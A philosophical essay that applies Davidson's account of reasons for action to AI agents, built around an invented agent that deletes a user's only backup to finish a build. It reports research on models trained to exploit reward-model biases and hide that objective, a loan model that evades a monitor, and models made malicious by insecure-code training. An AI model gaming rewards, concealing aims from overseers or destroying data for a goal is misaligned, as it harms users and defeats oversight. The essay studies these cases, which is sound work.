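# Belief-Desire Explanation of AI Agents' Actions and the Explanation of Non-Intentional Failures

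## How reasons explain actions: Davidson's account

People usually explain what someone did by naming something the person wanted and something the person believed. A woman takes an umbrella because she wants to stay dry and thinks it will rain. Philosophers call this belief-desire explanation. Whether it also fits artificial intelligence systems now matters in practice, because these systems run commands, edit files and send messages for their users, and some of them do damage. When one deletes files it should have kept, the first explanation that comes to mind is often something like "it wanted to finish the job and thought the files were junk". For that explanation to be more than a figure of speech, the system must have had something like the want and the belief, and both must have contributed to what it did.

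The systems at issue are learned agents, meaning AI systems that take actions and whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules. In most current ones, the trained part is a large language model, a network that produces text. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines agents in its post *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". A tool is anything the model can operate by writing text, such as a command shell, a file editor or a web search. On each turn of the loop, the model reads its instructions and the record so far, usually writes out its reasoning (its chain of thought), and issues a tool call. Ordinary software executes the call and adds the result to the record, which the model reads on the next turn. *Context engineering* (Isabella He, 2026) describes how tool results, the model's reasoning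 and the user's messages accumulate as the agent runs, so an action late in a task may depend on something from many steps earlier.

In an invented case, a developer tells such an agent to finish a software build, which turns source code into a program that runs. The build stops because the disk is full. The agent searches the disk, finds a large directory, deletes it and restarts the build, which succeeds. The directory held the only backup of the developer's data.

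The list of commands the agent ran does not show why it made the deletion. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) argues more generally that outputs alone cannot show why an agent fails. It splits an agent's decision into a belief about the state of the environment, a preference structure over outcomes, and a mechanism that turns the two into a choice. Philosophers of action have debated a similar division since the 1960s.

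### The two parts of a primary reason

The standard source is "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", a 1963 paper by the American philosopher Donald Davidson and the first essay in his collection *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Davidson calls explaining an action by the agent's reasons "rationalisation", without the word's usual suggestion of making excuses after the fact.

Davidson holds that whenever someone acts for a reason, he has a pro attitude toward actions of a certain kind and believes that what he is doing is an action of that kind. Davidson calls this pair the person's primary reason. He uses "pro attitude" broadly, to cover desires, urges, moral views, social conventions, a lifelong taste for loud company and a momentary whim. Someone can have a pro attitude toward an action without thinking it worth doing. Davidson's example is a man who has a yen all his life to drink a can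 of paint but doesn't believe it worth doing, even at the moment he gives in.

In conversation, people usually mention only the belief or the pro attitude and leave the listener to infer the other. Someone who says he is pulling weeds because he wants a beautiful lawn need not add that he thinks weeding helps. "It deleted the directory to free space" also leaves the belief unstated. The full explanation is that the agent had a pro attitude toward actions that free disk space, presumably because it aimed to finish the build, and believed that deleting this directory would be such an action. This explanation assumes both states, though whether a trained network can have either is contested.

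A primary reason also justifies the action, though only in a sense that Davidson calls anaemic. *Intention*, Ferrero's survey of Davidson's views on the subject, sets out the logic as a syllogism, which also fits the disk example. Any act that frees space has something to be said for it; deleting this directory will free space; so deleting this directory has something to be said for it. It does not follow that the deletion is the best thing to do, or even a sensible one, since the agent may have had far better reasons to leave the directory alone. The belief can also be false and still explain the action. If I step on your toes because I think you stepped on mine, my belief explains what I did even if you never touched me.

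### Why the reason has to be a cause

Davidson holds that the primary reason for an action is its cause. His main argument relies on the fact that someone can have a reason for an action and perform the action, yet not do it for that reason. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* gives the example of a man who wants to watch his favourite programme, believes that turning on the television is the way to do it, and turns it on. He may still have turned it on because he was lonely and wanted company. Both reasons fit what he did, so fit alone cannot determine which one he acted on. Davidson proposes that if the man acted *because* he was lonely, his loneliness caused the action in the ordinary sense.

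In 1963 this was a minority view. Philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein held that a causal explanation brings an event under a law, while an explanation by reasons fits an action into a larger pattern of rational behaviour. They concluded, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* recounts, that explaining an action by reasons had nothing to do with explaining it causally. Davidson agrees that giving a reason redescribes an action and places it in a larger pattern. But redescribing an event is compatible with citing its cause (a doctor who calls an injury a burn has done both), and fitting the pattern doesn't settle whether the agent acted for that reason. He takes a case from one of his opponents, A. I. Melden, in which a driver approaches a turn, knows that he ought to signal, knows that raising his arm is the way to signal, and raises his arm. All of that could be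 true of a driver who raised his arm to wave at a friend.

Davidson answers two objections that also matter for machines. The first is that beliefs and attitudes are standing states, whereas causes are events. He replies that people often name states as causes, as when they say a bridge collapsed because of a structural defect, and that there is usually a triggering event too, such as the moment when the driver notices his turn. In the disk case, the obvious candidate is the arrival of the error message. The second objection is that causes require laws, and nobody has a law that connects wanting with doing. Davidson agrees that nobody has such a law, but he denies that anyone needs one to identify a cause. Someone who sees a rock go through a window is certain that the rock broke it, even if he cannot state a law that predicts which blows break which windows. Davidson holds that some law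 must cover any case in which a reason causes an action, but its terms may be neurological, chemical or physical. If he is right, an investigator can claim that a want caused a deletion without having a predictive psychology of language models, but still needs evidence that this want made the difference.

Davidson's argument falls short of a proof. He challenges his opponents to say what, other than causation, could distinguish the reason someone acted on from a reason he merely had, and he openly rests his case on the lack of a satisfactory alternative. Opponents have since offered alternatives, and Capraru, who agrees with Davidson's conclusion, thinks in *Why are people often rational?* that they have met the challenge as Davidson posed it. Even so, *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a later history of the debate, credits Davidson's paper with bringing down the earlier consensus and making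 the causal view dominant.

The distinction also applies to the disk example. Suppose the agent also had a standing instruction to keep shared disks tidy. It then had two reasons to delete a large old directory, and either would make the deletion intelligible. If it acted on the tidiness instruction, it would probably have deleted the directory on a half-empty disk too, and freeing up space before the next build will not protect the next backup. Researchers who study deception by language models have met the same problem and adopted Davidson's formulation. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) asks for causal evidence that the objective attributed to a model organises its behaviour, and adds that this demand does not presuppose human-like consciousness or a theory of free will.

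### One action under several descriptions

A man flips a switch, turns on the light and illuminates the room. Without knowing it, he also alerts a prowler to the fact that he is home. Davidson treats this as one action with four descriptions. The man's wanting to turn on the light explains why he flipped the switch but not why he alerted the prowler, even though the flipping and the alerting are the same event. A reason therefore explains an action only under certain descriptions. Otherwise, we would have to conclude that the man alerted the prowler because he wanted to turn on the light.

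Reasons therefore explain an action *under a description*, a phrase that G. E. M. Anscombe introduced. Davidson builds this idea into his condition on primary reasons. A reason R is an agent's primary reason for performing an action A under the description d only if R consists of a pro attitude toward actions with a certain property and a belief that A, under the description d, has that property. The man believed that his act, as a flipping of the switch, would turn on the light, but he had no belief about it as an alerting of prowlers.

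This condition and the causal one do separate jobs. Asarnow (2021), in *Action and Rationalization*, points out that causation holds between events however anyone describes them, so whatever caused the flipping also caused the alerting. Causation alone cannot sort the intentional descriptions from the others; for that, the content of the belief and the attitude has to match the description. Matching content, for its part, cannot tell the reason that operated from one that stood idle. (Even together the two conditions are not quite sufficient, since a want and a belief can also bring about the wanted movement by accident, for instance by unnerving the agent.)

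In "Agency" (1971), Davidson uses the same idea to distinguish what people do from what merely happens to them. A person is the agent of an event if what he did was intentional under some description. In Davidson's example, if I spill my coffee on purpose, spilling it is my action. It is still my action if I empty my cup on purpose, thinking it holds tea, because spilling the coffee and emptying the cup are the same event. If you jog my hand and the coffee spills, I have not acted.

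In the disk example, by writing one command, the agent deletes a directory, frees space, lets the build finish and destroys the only backup. Davidson thought that all of a person's actions are bodily movements, which can also be described by their effects; a written tool call seems the nearest thing a language-model agent has to a bodily movement. The deletion is intentional under the description "freeing space", but if no thought of a backup played any part in the agent's reason, it is not intentional under the description "destroying the backup".

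### Bad aims, mistakes and non-intentional failures

That proviso matters, because the same command could have come about in quite different ways.

Suppose the agent knew what the directory held and wanted it gone, perhaps because the backup preserved evidence of an earlier botched change. The agent then had a bad aim, even if all its beliefs were true and its planning was faultless, and it acted intentionally under the description that appals the developer. In a probably more realistic case, the agent knew that this was the only backup and had nothing against backups, but cared more about the build. Ferrero describes a parallel case in which an electrician flips a switch to test a circuit, foresees that the room will light up, and does not care either way. Ferrero finds no explicit answer in Davidson to whether she illuminates the room intentionally. The answer hardly matters for sorting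 failures, because the agent foresaw what it would do and went wrong in how it ranked the outcomes, so the case belongs with the bad aims.

On the most natural reading of the story, though, the agent believed the directory was left over from earlier builds. This is a mistake, a failure due to a false belief or a misread instruction. Davidson's naval officer makes the same kind of mistake when he torpedoes a ship he believes is the *Tirpitz* and sinks the *Bismarck*. The developer shared the agent's aim. A belief and a pro attitude explain the deletion completely, and the falsity of the belief explains why acting on a harmless aim caused harm.

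Or suppose that the agent knew which directory was the backup and had decided to delete a different one, but issued a command that named the backup by mistake. It did not believe that the backup was expendable, and it did not want to delete it. The deletion is a non-intentional failure because no belief and pro attitude of the agent explains it under any relevant description. Such failures include slips like this one and habits triggered by a familiar cue.

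The word "relevant" is there because of Davidson's test for agency. The agent that wrote the wrong name did mean to issue a delete command, so by that test its slip was still an action, just as a miscalculation is still a calculation. (Davidson calls miscalculated sums mistakes too. Reserving the word for failures caused by a false belief or a misread instruction distinguishes them from slips.) However, the explanation must show why the agent deleted this directory rather than another, not just why it issued a delete command. A reason explains this when the agent took the backup for leftovers, but not when it wrote the wrong name.

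An agent can do something unintended and still act for a reason, though everyday speech can obscure this. Both the mistaken agent and the slipping agent destroyed the backup without intending to, but the mistaken agent had what it took to be a good reason for deleting that directory. Foolish actions can also be done for a reason. Asarnow discusses Thomas Nagel's case of a thirsty person who tries to put a coin into a pencil sharpener, which is highly irrational but still intentional. Davidson observes that people who say they did something "for no reason" usually mean that they had no *further* reason beyond wanting to do it.

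When a developer establishes that the agent never meant to destroy the backup, this rules out a wish to destroy it but leaves the other explanations open. If the agent mistook the directory for leftovers, a label reading "only backup, do not delete" would probably have stopped it. If the agent typed the wrong name, the label would probably not have helped, because the agent already knew that the directory was the only backup and should not be deleted.

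## What could count as belief and desire in a learned agent

Every explanation of the deleted backup attributes beliefs and pro attitudes to the agent. This is fairly uncontroversial when a programmer wrote them into the agent.

### Agents with programmed beliefs and goals

Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents are programs that separately store their beliefs, their goals and the plans they have committed to. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, define one as a model ⟨S, B, G, Π⟩, where S is the set of possible states of the world, B holds the robot's current beliefs, G holds its goals and Π is a library of plans. Each plan has a trigger, a condition and a list of steps. When an event matches the trigger and the beliefs in B entail the condition, the robot adopts the plan as its intention and works through the steps.

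Because the agent uses these items to choose, software can derive a reason explanation from them. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) illustrates this with an agent whose goal is to get coffee. Its options form a tree with three branches. Coffee from the kitchen is free but poor, and the agent needs a staff card, either its own or a colleague's. Coffee from Ann's office is free and decent, but Ann has to be in. Coffee from the shop is good but costs money. Suppose the agent has money, both cards are available and Ann is out. The agent fetches its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee there.

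When a user asks why it fetched its own card, an algorithm looks for three kinds of factor:

- For desires, it climbs the tree from the action and collects the goals above it. It skips goals that merely offer a choice, because "I want kitchen coffee" is more informative than "I want coffee".
- For beliefs, it collects the conditions that made the action possible and the unmet conditions that ruled out other options.
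- For preferences, which Winikoff calls valuings, it looks for options that were open to the agent and that the agent did not take.

The answer has six parts. The agent wanted kitchen coffee. It believed that it had its own card, that a staff card was available and that Ann was out. It preferred its own card to a colleague's, and kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If the user asks why it took its own card *rather than a colleague's*, only two parts remain, its belief that it had its own card and its preference for using that one.

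This is a primary reason in Davidson's sense, with some extra detail, and it meets his causal condition as well. If a programmer removes the belief that a staff card is available, the kitchen plan never starts. The explanation is therefore true by construction, at least as far as the beliefs and goals go. The valuings are weaker, since the basic algorithm infers a preference from the choice itself and would report one even if the program had picked at random. (A true explanation also isn't always a welcome one. In a study with human participants, Winikoff found no clear benefit from giving explanations, and in some situations a full explanation did worse than none.)

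*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "harness" for the ordinary software that runs a learned agent's language model in a loop. Programmers write the harness, but the model chooses the actions, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers without labelling any of them as a belief or a goal. A developer can make the harness keep a file headed "goals", but nothing in the agent's construction ensures that its next command depends on what the file contains. Whether such an agent has beliefs and desires therefore depends partly on what beliefs and desires are.

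### Three tests for belief and desire

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) review the main philosophical theories of belief and desire and argue that some existing agents satisfy nearly all of them. Their chief example is a group of agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent has a memory stream, a text file that describes its occupation, relationships and goals. The program records the agent's observations there as English sentences. It also selects important memories and has a language model draw generalisations from them and then write a plan for the day. One agent, whose description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, met every resident of the town, invited them, asked what activities they would like, and worked their answers into its plans.

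Dispositional theories identify beliefs and desires with dispositions to act. In the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's version, a desire for P is a disposition to do things that would probably bring P about if the agent's beliefs were true. A belief that P is a disposition to do things that would probably satisfy the agent's desires if P and the agent's other beliefs were true. Each definition uses the other, so the test applies to the agent's whole pattern of behaviour. The party planner appears to pass because its actions tended to bring about a successful party, given what its memory stream contained about the town.

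On interpretationist theories, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini attribute to Davidson and Daniel Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if an interpreter can use them to make sense of its behaviour as rational. Dennett's "intentional stance" is the strategy of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The party planner also fits this account well, because its many conversations that day would have little in common without the goal of a party.

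Representational theories are more demanding about what happens inside the agent. Jerry Fodor requires beliefs and desires to be states that have causal powers and are semantically evaluable, meaning true or false, or satisfied or unsatisfied. The generalisations of common-sense psychology must also largely hold of these states, such as the rule that people tend to do what they believe will get them what they want. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that the sentences in a memory stream meet all three conditions. English sentences are semantically evaluable, their presence in the memory stream affects what the agent does, and an observer can use them to reason about its behaviour. Fodor also held that people think in an inner language, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that these agents think in English.

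A few theories make it harder for a learned agent to count as having beliefs or desires. Eric Schwitzgebel holds that believing something partly consists in being disposed to have certain conscious experiences, so an agent without consciousness could at most be a borderline believer. If desiring something means being disposed to take pleasure when it seems to be the case, an agent that feels nothing has no desires. Psychofunctionalism, which defines mental states by their role in an empirical theory of human cognition, may exclude any system that works very differently from a human. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that most theories of belief and desire do not require consciousness, and that people could plausibly recognise beliefs in visiting aliens before knowing whether the aliens were conscious.

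Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also consider whether their argument proves too much, since it might attribute beliefs and desires to fictional characters. A novelist may work out what each character would do given that character's beliefs and desires, and the characters will then behave as rationally as the residents of Smallville. They answer with the case of a marionette. However complex its behaviour, the puppeteer's thoughts about each movement explain that movement. They suggest that a system has mental states of its own only if its behaviour can be explained without appeal to someone else's mental states about that behaviour. By this standard, the agent that deleted the backup was not a marionette, because the developer asked for a finished build and had no thoughts about deleting that directory.

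It is less clear how far the argument extends beyond Smallville. The Smallville agents are designed to have their goals written out in sentences, so they resemble BDI agents that use a language model for planning. A coding agent also has a written record, and the instruction to finish the build is a reasonable counterpart to a stated goal, but the belief that the directory held leftovers may not appear in that record. If the agent deleted the directory without writing about its contents, a representationalist has to look for the belief in the model's activations, the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. Even a belief that is written down has to cause the agent's action, and a model can read a note and then act against it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that language models outside an architecture like Smallville's have desires stable enough for the models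 to count as agents.

### Davidson's stricter conditions

Davidson is an interpretationist, but he requires considerably more than behaviour that makes sense. He wrote directly about computers in two essays from 1990, reprinted in his *Problems of Rationality* (2004).

One condition for having a belief or desire is having many other attitudes connected to it. In Davidson's view, a chess computer does not play chess, because playing chess requires wanting to win, or at least understanding what winning is. That requires a general idea of winning, of rules, and of activities that people pursue for their own sake. Ordinary desires also compete with other desires and fade when repeatedly frustrated. Davidson makes the same point about belief with a computer that stores a timetable. It can supply the departure time of a flight from Turin to London, but it doesn't know when the flight leaves, because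 it doesn't know what a flight is or where Turin is. Davidson holds that until a system has much of the basic information that people have, we can say that information and goals are *represented* in it, but not that it *has* them. The same would apply to the coffee agent, which has no idea what coffee is, even though an item labelled as a desire for kitchen coffee directs what it does.

Davidson also requires language. Notes from the Wired's *Rational Animals by Donald Davidson* (2025), a blog summary of his 1982 essay, begins with Norman Malcolm's story of a dog that chases a cat and barks up an oak, although the cat has gone up a maple. It seems natural to say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. But the oak may also be the oldest tree around, and Davidson sees no good way to decide whether the dog thinks the cat went up the oldest tree, or even whether it thinks of the oak as a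 tree, something that grows and can burn. He also argues that having beliefs requires the concept of a belief. Someone who expects a coin in his pocket and finds none is surprised, and his surprise involves an awareness that what he believed was false. Davidson thinks that only communication gives a creature this contrast between how it takes things to be and how they are. According to the summary, he admits that he has no direct argument for this last step. His conclusion also denies beliefs to dogs and to infants who cannot yet speak, which is hard to accept without a complete argument.

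In *Triangulation Triangulated*, Ludwig distinguishes Davidson's use of communication to explain the idea of objective truth from his use of it to settle what a thought is about. Causal relations to the environment can't settle this alone, because any response has many causes. Davidson therefore appeals to two speakers who respond to each other and to a common cause of their similar responses.

The essay "Turing's Test" applies this to machines. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden computer and tries to tell which is which. Davidson simplifies the set-up to one hidden object and asks whether the interrogator can find out if it thinks. If it answers in good English and shows knowledge of the world, the interrogator can conclude that thought is responsible for the answers, but a programmer may have done the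 thinking. The programmer may have understood how words connect to things but given the machine only connections between words and other words. To find out whether the machine means anything, the interrogator has to see how its words depend on objects and events that both of them can observe. Davidson's complaint is therefore that the test "does not allow enough of what is outside to be observed", not that it relies on external evidence.

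Present behaviour is still not enough, because thoughts need a history. A machine with a camera might produce the sentence "That's a dog" whenever a dog is in range, just because an engineer built it to. In the companion essay, lightning strikes a rotten log in a swamp and by chance creates an exact physical copy of Davidson. The copy seems to recognise his friends and speak English, but Davidson denies that it has any thoughts, because it has had no past dealings with the things its words seem to be about. Neither the accidental origin nor the material matters in itself. Davidson writes that he would not change his mind about Dennett's mental powers if Dennett turned out to be made of silicon chips. He concludes that an artefact could think if it resembled a person in important ways and had the right kind of history.

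Current agents come closer to meeting these conditions than any computer that Davidson discusses. A language model can answer questions about flights, Turin and the days of the week, and can combine the answers, so his objection to the timetable computer no longer applies in that form. Desires that compete and grow stale are harder to find. Besides exchanging typed messages with an agent, a developer can watch it read an error message, inspect a disk and change its approach, and she can inspect the same disk herself.

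The history is more doubtful. Most of what a language model has learned about dogs comes from text, and so from other people's experience of dogs. Davidson observes that nobody born long after the Civil War can remember it, however much they have heard about it. But remembering is an especially demanding case, and people acquire many concepts mainly from what others tell them. An agent trained on software tasks, however, has run commands on real file systems and received the results. On Davidson's own terms, there might be a stronger case for saying that it believes a directory is junk than for saying that it believes anything about an animal. He allows that thinking is a matter of degree, as in a growing child.

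### Evidence from implanted beliefs and goals

Philosophical conditions for belief and desire don't settle what a particular model believes or wants. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses several attempts to find out. Some researchers train probes, classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to separate true statements from false ones. A successful probe shows that the activations carry this information, but a further experiment is needed to show that the model's actions depend on it.

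Other researchers try to implant a belief. They generate documents from a fictional world in which some claim is true, train a model on them, and check whether the model now treats the claim as true. Slocum and colleagues, whose work Smith and colleagues cite, found that the method works only sometimes and fails more often when the claim is implausible. The method also doesn't solve the original problem, because researchers still need the same tests for an implanted belief as for any other. The model may be treating the claim as true only as part of a fiction.

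There is less evidence about desires. One would expect an agent with real preferences to be reasonably coherent. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it should prefer A to C, and rewording the options should not reverse its choice. According to Smith and colleagues, whether language models have any drives, and which ones, is an active and contested area of research.

Researchers can get around this uncertainty by creating the desire themselves. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) reports an experiment involving a reward model, a second AI system that imitates human judgement to score a chatbot's answers during training. The researchers invented 52 biases that reward models might have, such as giving high scores to any recipe containing chocolate. They used documents written by a model to teach Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models really had all 52. They then trained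 it to exploit 47 of them and held back the other five.

The resulting model also exploited biases that it had never been trained to exploit. Separate habits would not explain this, since a habit of putting chocolate in recipes would not lead a model to exploit an unrelated bias that it has only read about. The 52 behaviours had nothing in common except that, according to what the model had learned, reward models scored them highly. The explanation has the form of a primary reason. The model had a pro attitude toward actions that reward models rate highly, and it believed that adding chocolate was such an action. The same pro attitude explains why it acted on a further bias when it learned of one, as someone with a standing goal would.

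The researchers next trained the model to conceal this objective and gave it to four teams who did not know what was wrong with it. After the teams had investigated freely, the researchers told each one about one of the odd behaviours and asked it to explain the root cause and list whatever else the model did for the same reason. Three teams succeeded, chiefly because they found the training documents about the biases. The fourth, which had no access to the training data, failed. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from one experiment with four teams, and notes that real training data may not contain a small set of documents that explains everything.

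A smaller result matters more for Davidson's causal condition. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into features, many of which a person can interpret. While the model wrote a recipe, features related to reward-model biases were active alongside features related to cooking. The researchers switched the bias features on and off and found that these features caused the model to include chocolate, so the evidence goes beyond a good fit between the attributed reason and the behaviour.

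The experiment is good evidence that a learned model can have a state that works like a desire, combining with new beliefs and helping to produce actions. It cannot show how often ordinary training produces such a state. Here too, the model may have been playing along with a fiction, since the researchers implanted the beliefs with invented documents.

### When both beliefs and desires are unknown

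Unlike most investigators, the audit's designers knew what the model was trying to achieve. This helps because, according to Smith and colleagues, knowing any two of belief, desire and action often lets an observer make a reasonable guess at the third. Observers usually know two of the three for an animal. Its main drives are feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating, so someone who watches a hungry dog head for the kitchen counter can infer that it believes there is food there. With a language model, an observer sees the action but is unsure of both the desires and the beliefs.

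The training process doesn't supply the missing drive. Smith and colleagues compare the claim that a model's goal is to reduce its training loss (the measure of error that training minimises) to the claim that an animal's goal is to maximise its genetic fitness. Evolution selects for fitness, but we don't expect a dog to think about fitness.

Even when researchers know exactly what they rewarded, they may not know what the model learned to want. Smith and colleagues discuss a loan-assessment system from work by Farquhar and colleagues. One copy of a model summarises each application, and another copy decides from the summary. Training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model came to describe applicants from disfavoured backgrounds more critically, which let the bias influence decisions without being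 penalised. It might have been trying to conceal something from the monitor, or it might just have acquired a reflex to write critically about some applicants, with no aim concerning the monitor. Smith and colleagues guess that it was a reflex, because the training task was so narrow, but they say that telling which it was would take further investigation.

The deleted backup presents the same difficulty. The deletion is equally consistent with the agent mistaking the directory for leftover files and with it knowing about the backup but caring more about the build. Investigators could treat the deletion as evidence of a false belief if they could assume that the agent valued backups, or as evidence of bad priorities if they could assume that it knew about the backup, but they are not entitled to either assumption at the start.

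Investigators can test a belief-desire explanation counterfactually, by changing one feature of the situation and rerunning the agent to see whether its action changes. If an agent deleted a directory that held the only backup, for example, they might add a label saying that it is the only backup. The results are harder to interpret for language models than for animals, because a model's beliefs depend heavily on context and a model readily treats a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part. If the agent now leaves the directory alone, the label may have corrected a false belief, or it may have prompted the agent to act like a careful system administrator.

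An agent's actions can be evidence of what it believes, which is one advantage agents have over chatbots. A chatbot only makes statements, so when two of them conflict, there may be no way to tell which reflects its belief. But if an agent reports that a directory is junk and still copies it before deleting it, the copying is evidence that it doesn't believe the report.

Even with the best evidence, it may be indeterminate exactly what an agent believed. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who arrives at the office and says he left his keycard at home. There may be no fact about whether he believed it was on the bed, in a coat pocket or on some flat surface. Similarly, there could be no fact about whether an agent took a directory for "old build files", "a cache" or "junk". Investigators need to choose between these descriptions only if the agent would have treated a cache differently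 from junk.

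## Whose reasons they are: the network, the assistant character or the whole system

A belief and a pro attitude explain an action only if the same agent has both. If a developer wants to free disk space and her colleague believes that a certain directory is junk, neither of them yet has this reason for deleting it. With people, it is usually easy to tell whose states to look at. In the disk example, though, "the agent" might mean the trained network that computed the command, the character the network writes as (usually a helpful AI assistant), or the whole deployed system, which adds prompts, memory files, tools and sometimes other agents to the network. The developer who asks whether "it" knew about the backup could get a different answer for each.

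### The network as a player of parts

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the tokens so far, written P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). Software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the network again. A developer can turn such a model into a chatbot by placing a description of a helpful assistant and some sample dialogue before the user's first message. A likely continuation is then what an assistant of that description would say. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) describe this as role-play in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. They argue that people can still talk about the character's beliefs and goals without ascribing any to the network.

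The comparison with an actor is imperfect because an actor usually knows the part in advance. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the difference with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks questions about it, then gives up and asks for the answer. The chatbot names an object that fits all its earlier replies. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits, which couldn't happen if it had settled on one at the start. They suggest that the model similarly maintains a distribution over all the characters that fit the text so far, rather than settling on one.

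The deleted directory could be like the object in the game. If the agent wrote nothing about the directory before deleting it, there may have been no settled belief that it held old build files. There may only have been a range of characters who would have issued the command, some because they took the files for a cache and others because they didn't care. Shanahan and colleagues note that the problem would not arise in the game if the model recorded its object in a hidden monologue. Most current agents do write out their reasoning before they act, so a belief stated there at least constrains what comes after it.

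Regenerating a model's answer also helps to distinguish kinds of false statement. A model that is making things up gives widely varying answers when sampled repeatedly, whereas a model playing an honest character with wrong information gives much the same answer each time. A model playing a deceiver may be just as consistent, but its answers should change with the listener. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a dishonest car dealer who lies about the car's age to a buyer who knows only its mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only its age. A tester can detect this deception by playing both buyers.

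On this account the network itself has no beliefs, preferences or goals, "not even simulated versions". The assistant mistook the directory for leftovers roughly as Hamlet mistakes the man behind the curtain for the king. But the assistant's mistake, unlike Hamlet's, had consequences outside the fiction, because the developer's data is gone. Shanahan and colleagues concede that once a model can send email or spend money, the difference between acting for itself and playing someone who does starts to look moot.

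Davidson's condition that a reason must cause the action it explains makes the difficulty sharper, because a fictional belief cannot cause a real deletion. The network's representation of what the character believes can cause one, but representing that someone believes something is not the same as believing it. The role-play account therefore places the reason's content in the character and its causal power in the network. Shanahan and colleagues also restrict their argument to base models, which have only learned to predict text. They allow that further training may blur the line between the network and its characters, and developers give today's agents a great deal of further training.

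### What further training does to the character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, extend the idea to trained assistants. They do not claim to have originated the basic picture. Anthropic writes in a shorter statement, *persona selection model*, that users are in an important sense "talking not to the AI itself but to a character".

The formal version of *the persona selection model* has four parts. First, a network trained to predict text (pre-training) learns a distribution over personas, meaning the people, fictional characters and AI systems that it can simulate. Second, developers train it on dialogues between a user and "the Assistant" (post-training), and each example serves as evidence about who the Assistant is. If an example pairs input x with response y, hypotheses that the Assistant would answer x with y gain weight, and competing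 hypotheses lose it. This narrows the distribution. Third, the current conversation narrows it further. Fourth, the Assistant's traits largely determine what the system does, so we can predict its behaviour by asking what the Assistant would do.

The model therefore predicts that rewarding a response during training makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. This would explain some odd experimental results. Researchers trained language models to insert security flaws into code that users had asked for, and in unrelated conversations the models then expressed wishes to harm humans. Someone who sabotages code is more likely than most people to be malicious. When the researchers changed the training prompts so that the user asked for insecure code, the broader malice did not appear, since writing bad code on request is little evidence of a person's character. Another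 language model, trained to use archaic names for birds, later claimed that the United States has 38 states, as if it were still the nineteenth century.

There is also evidence from inside the networks. Marks and colleagues cite work on OpenAI's GPT-4o in which researchers found a feature in the activations that also responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Strengthening this feature increased the misaligned behaviour, and suppressing it reduced the behaviour. Other researchers found a direction in activation space that corresponds to being an AI assistant. The same direction exists in the base model, where it seems to represent helpful, professional humans. These results bear on Davidson's condition because they show that a representation of character can help produce behaviour.

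Most of these results came before the model was stated in 2026, so it explains them more than it predicted them. It can also rather easily accommodate behaviour that resembles no persona. When an assistant says that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, Marks and colleagues attribute the error to the network's limits, as one might attribute a character's bad physics to the novelist's ignorance. They may well be right, but explaining errors this way makes the model harder to refute. They also warn that the features researchers can interpret may disproportionately be those left over from pre-training.

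The persona selection model gives the disk example a conventional belief-desire explanation, in which the beliefs and desires are the Assistant's. The Assistant wanted to finish the build and thought the directory held leftover files. The Assistant's traits carry over from one task to another, so if training had rewarded the agent for clearing obstacles without checking what they were, we would expect the same haste with databases and email.

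### Agency outside the character

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant explains all of the model's behavior, and they describe a range of views. At one end, the network is an alien agent (a "shoggoth", after a fictional monster) that wears the Assistant as a mask and could drop it. At the other, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own.

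These views bear on whether the Assistant merely acts out someone else's thoughts. If the network is like an operating system, it doesn't, because the network controls the Assistant no more than the laws of physics control us. If the network is a shoggoth, the Assistant is its puppet, and the Assistant's belief about leftover files would at best be part of the act.

Marks and colleagues report evidence against both extremes. Outside the chat format, trained models mostly behave like base models. Given a bare request for a poem about cats, Claude Opus 4.6 continued it as if it were a line in a data file, which one wouldn't expect of an agent with steady aims behind the Assistant character. But in another test, the researchers wrote a user message saying that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would get a harmless task if a coin came up heads and a request to help poison a city's water if it came up tails.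 They stopped the message just before the result and had the network continue it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, the trained network consistently favoured the outcome that the Assistant prefers, while its base model stayed near even odds.

In the coin test, the network was writing the user's words, so the Assistant's preferences showed up in text that the Assistant did not produce. The network may have acquired those preferences itself, or it may have learned to predict stories that turn out as the Assistant would like. The Assistant's traits may also just carry over into whatever the network writes. Marks and colleagues don't think the evidence shows which explanation is right.

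An intermediate view is that training builds a simple mechanism for choosing between personas. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play a lying Alice, or it might switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. If it switches, the user is misled even though neither character has a reason to mislead anyone, since Bob doesn't know what happened and Alice never answers. A coding agent might likewise discuss backups as a careful administrator and write its commands as a hurried contractor. Neither persona would have acted against a belief about the backup, and we would need to explain the switch between them.

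### When the owner is divided

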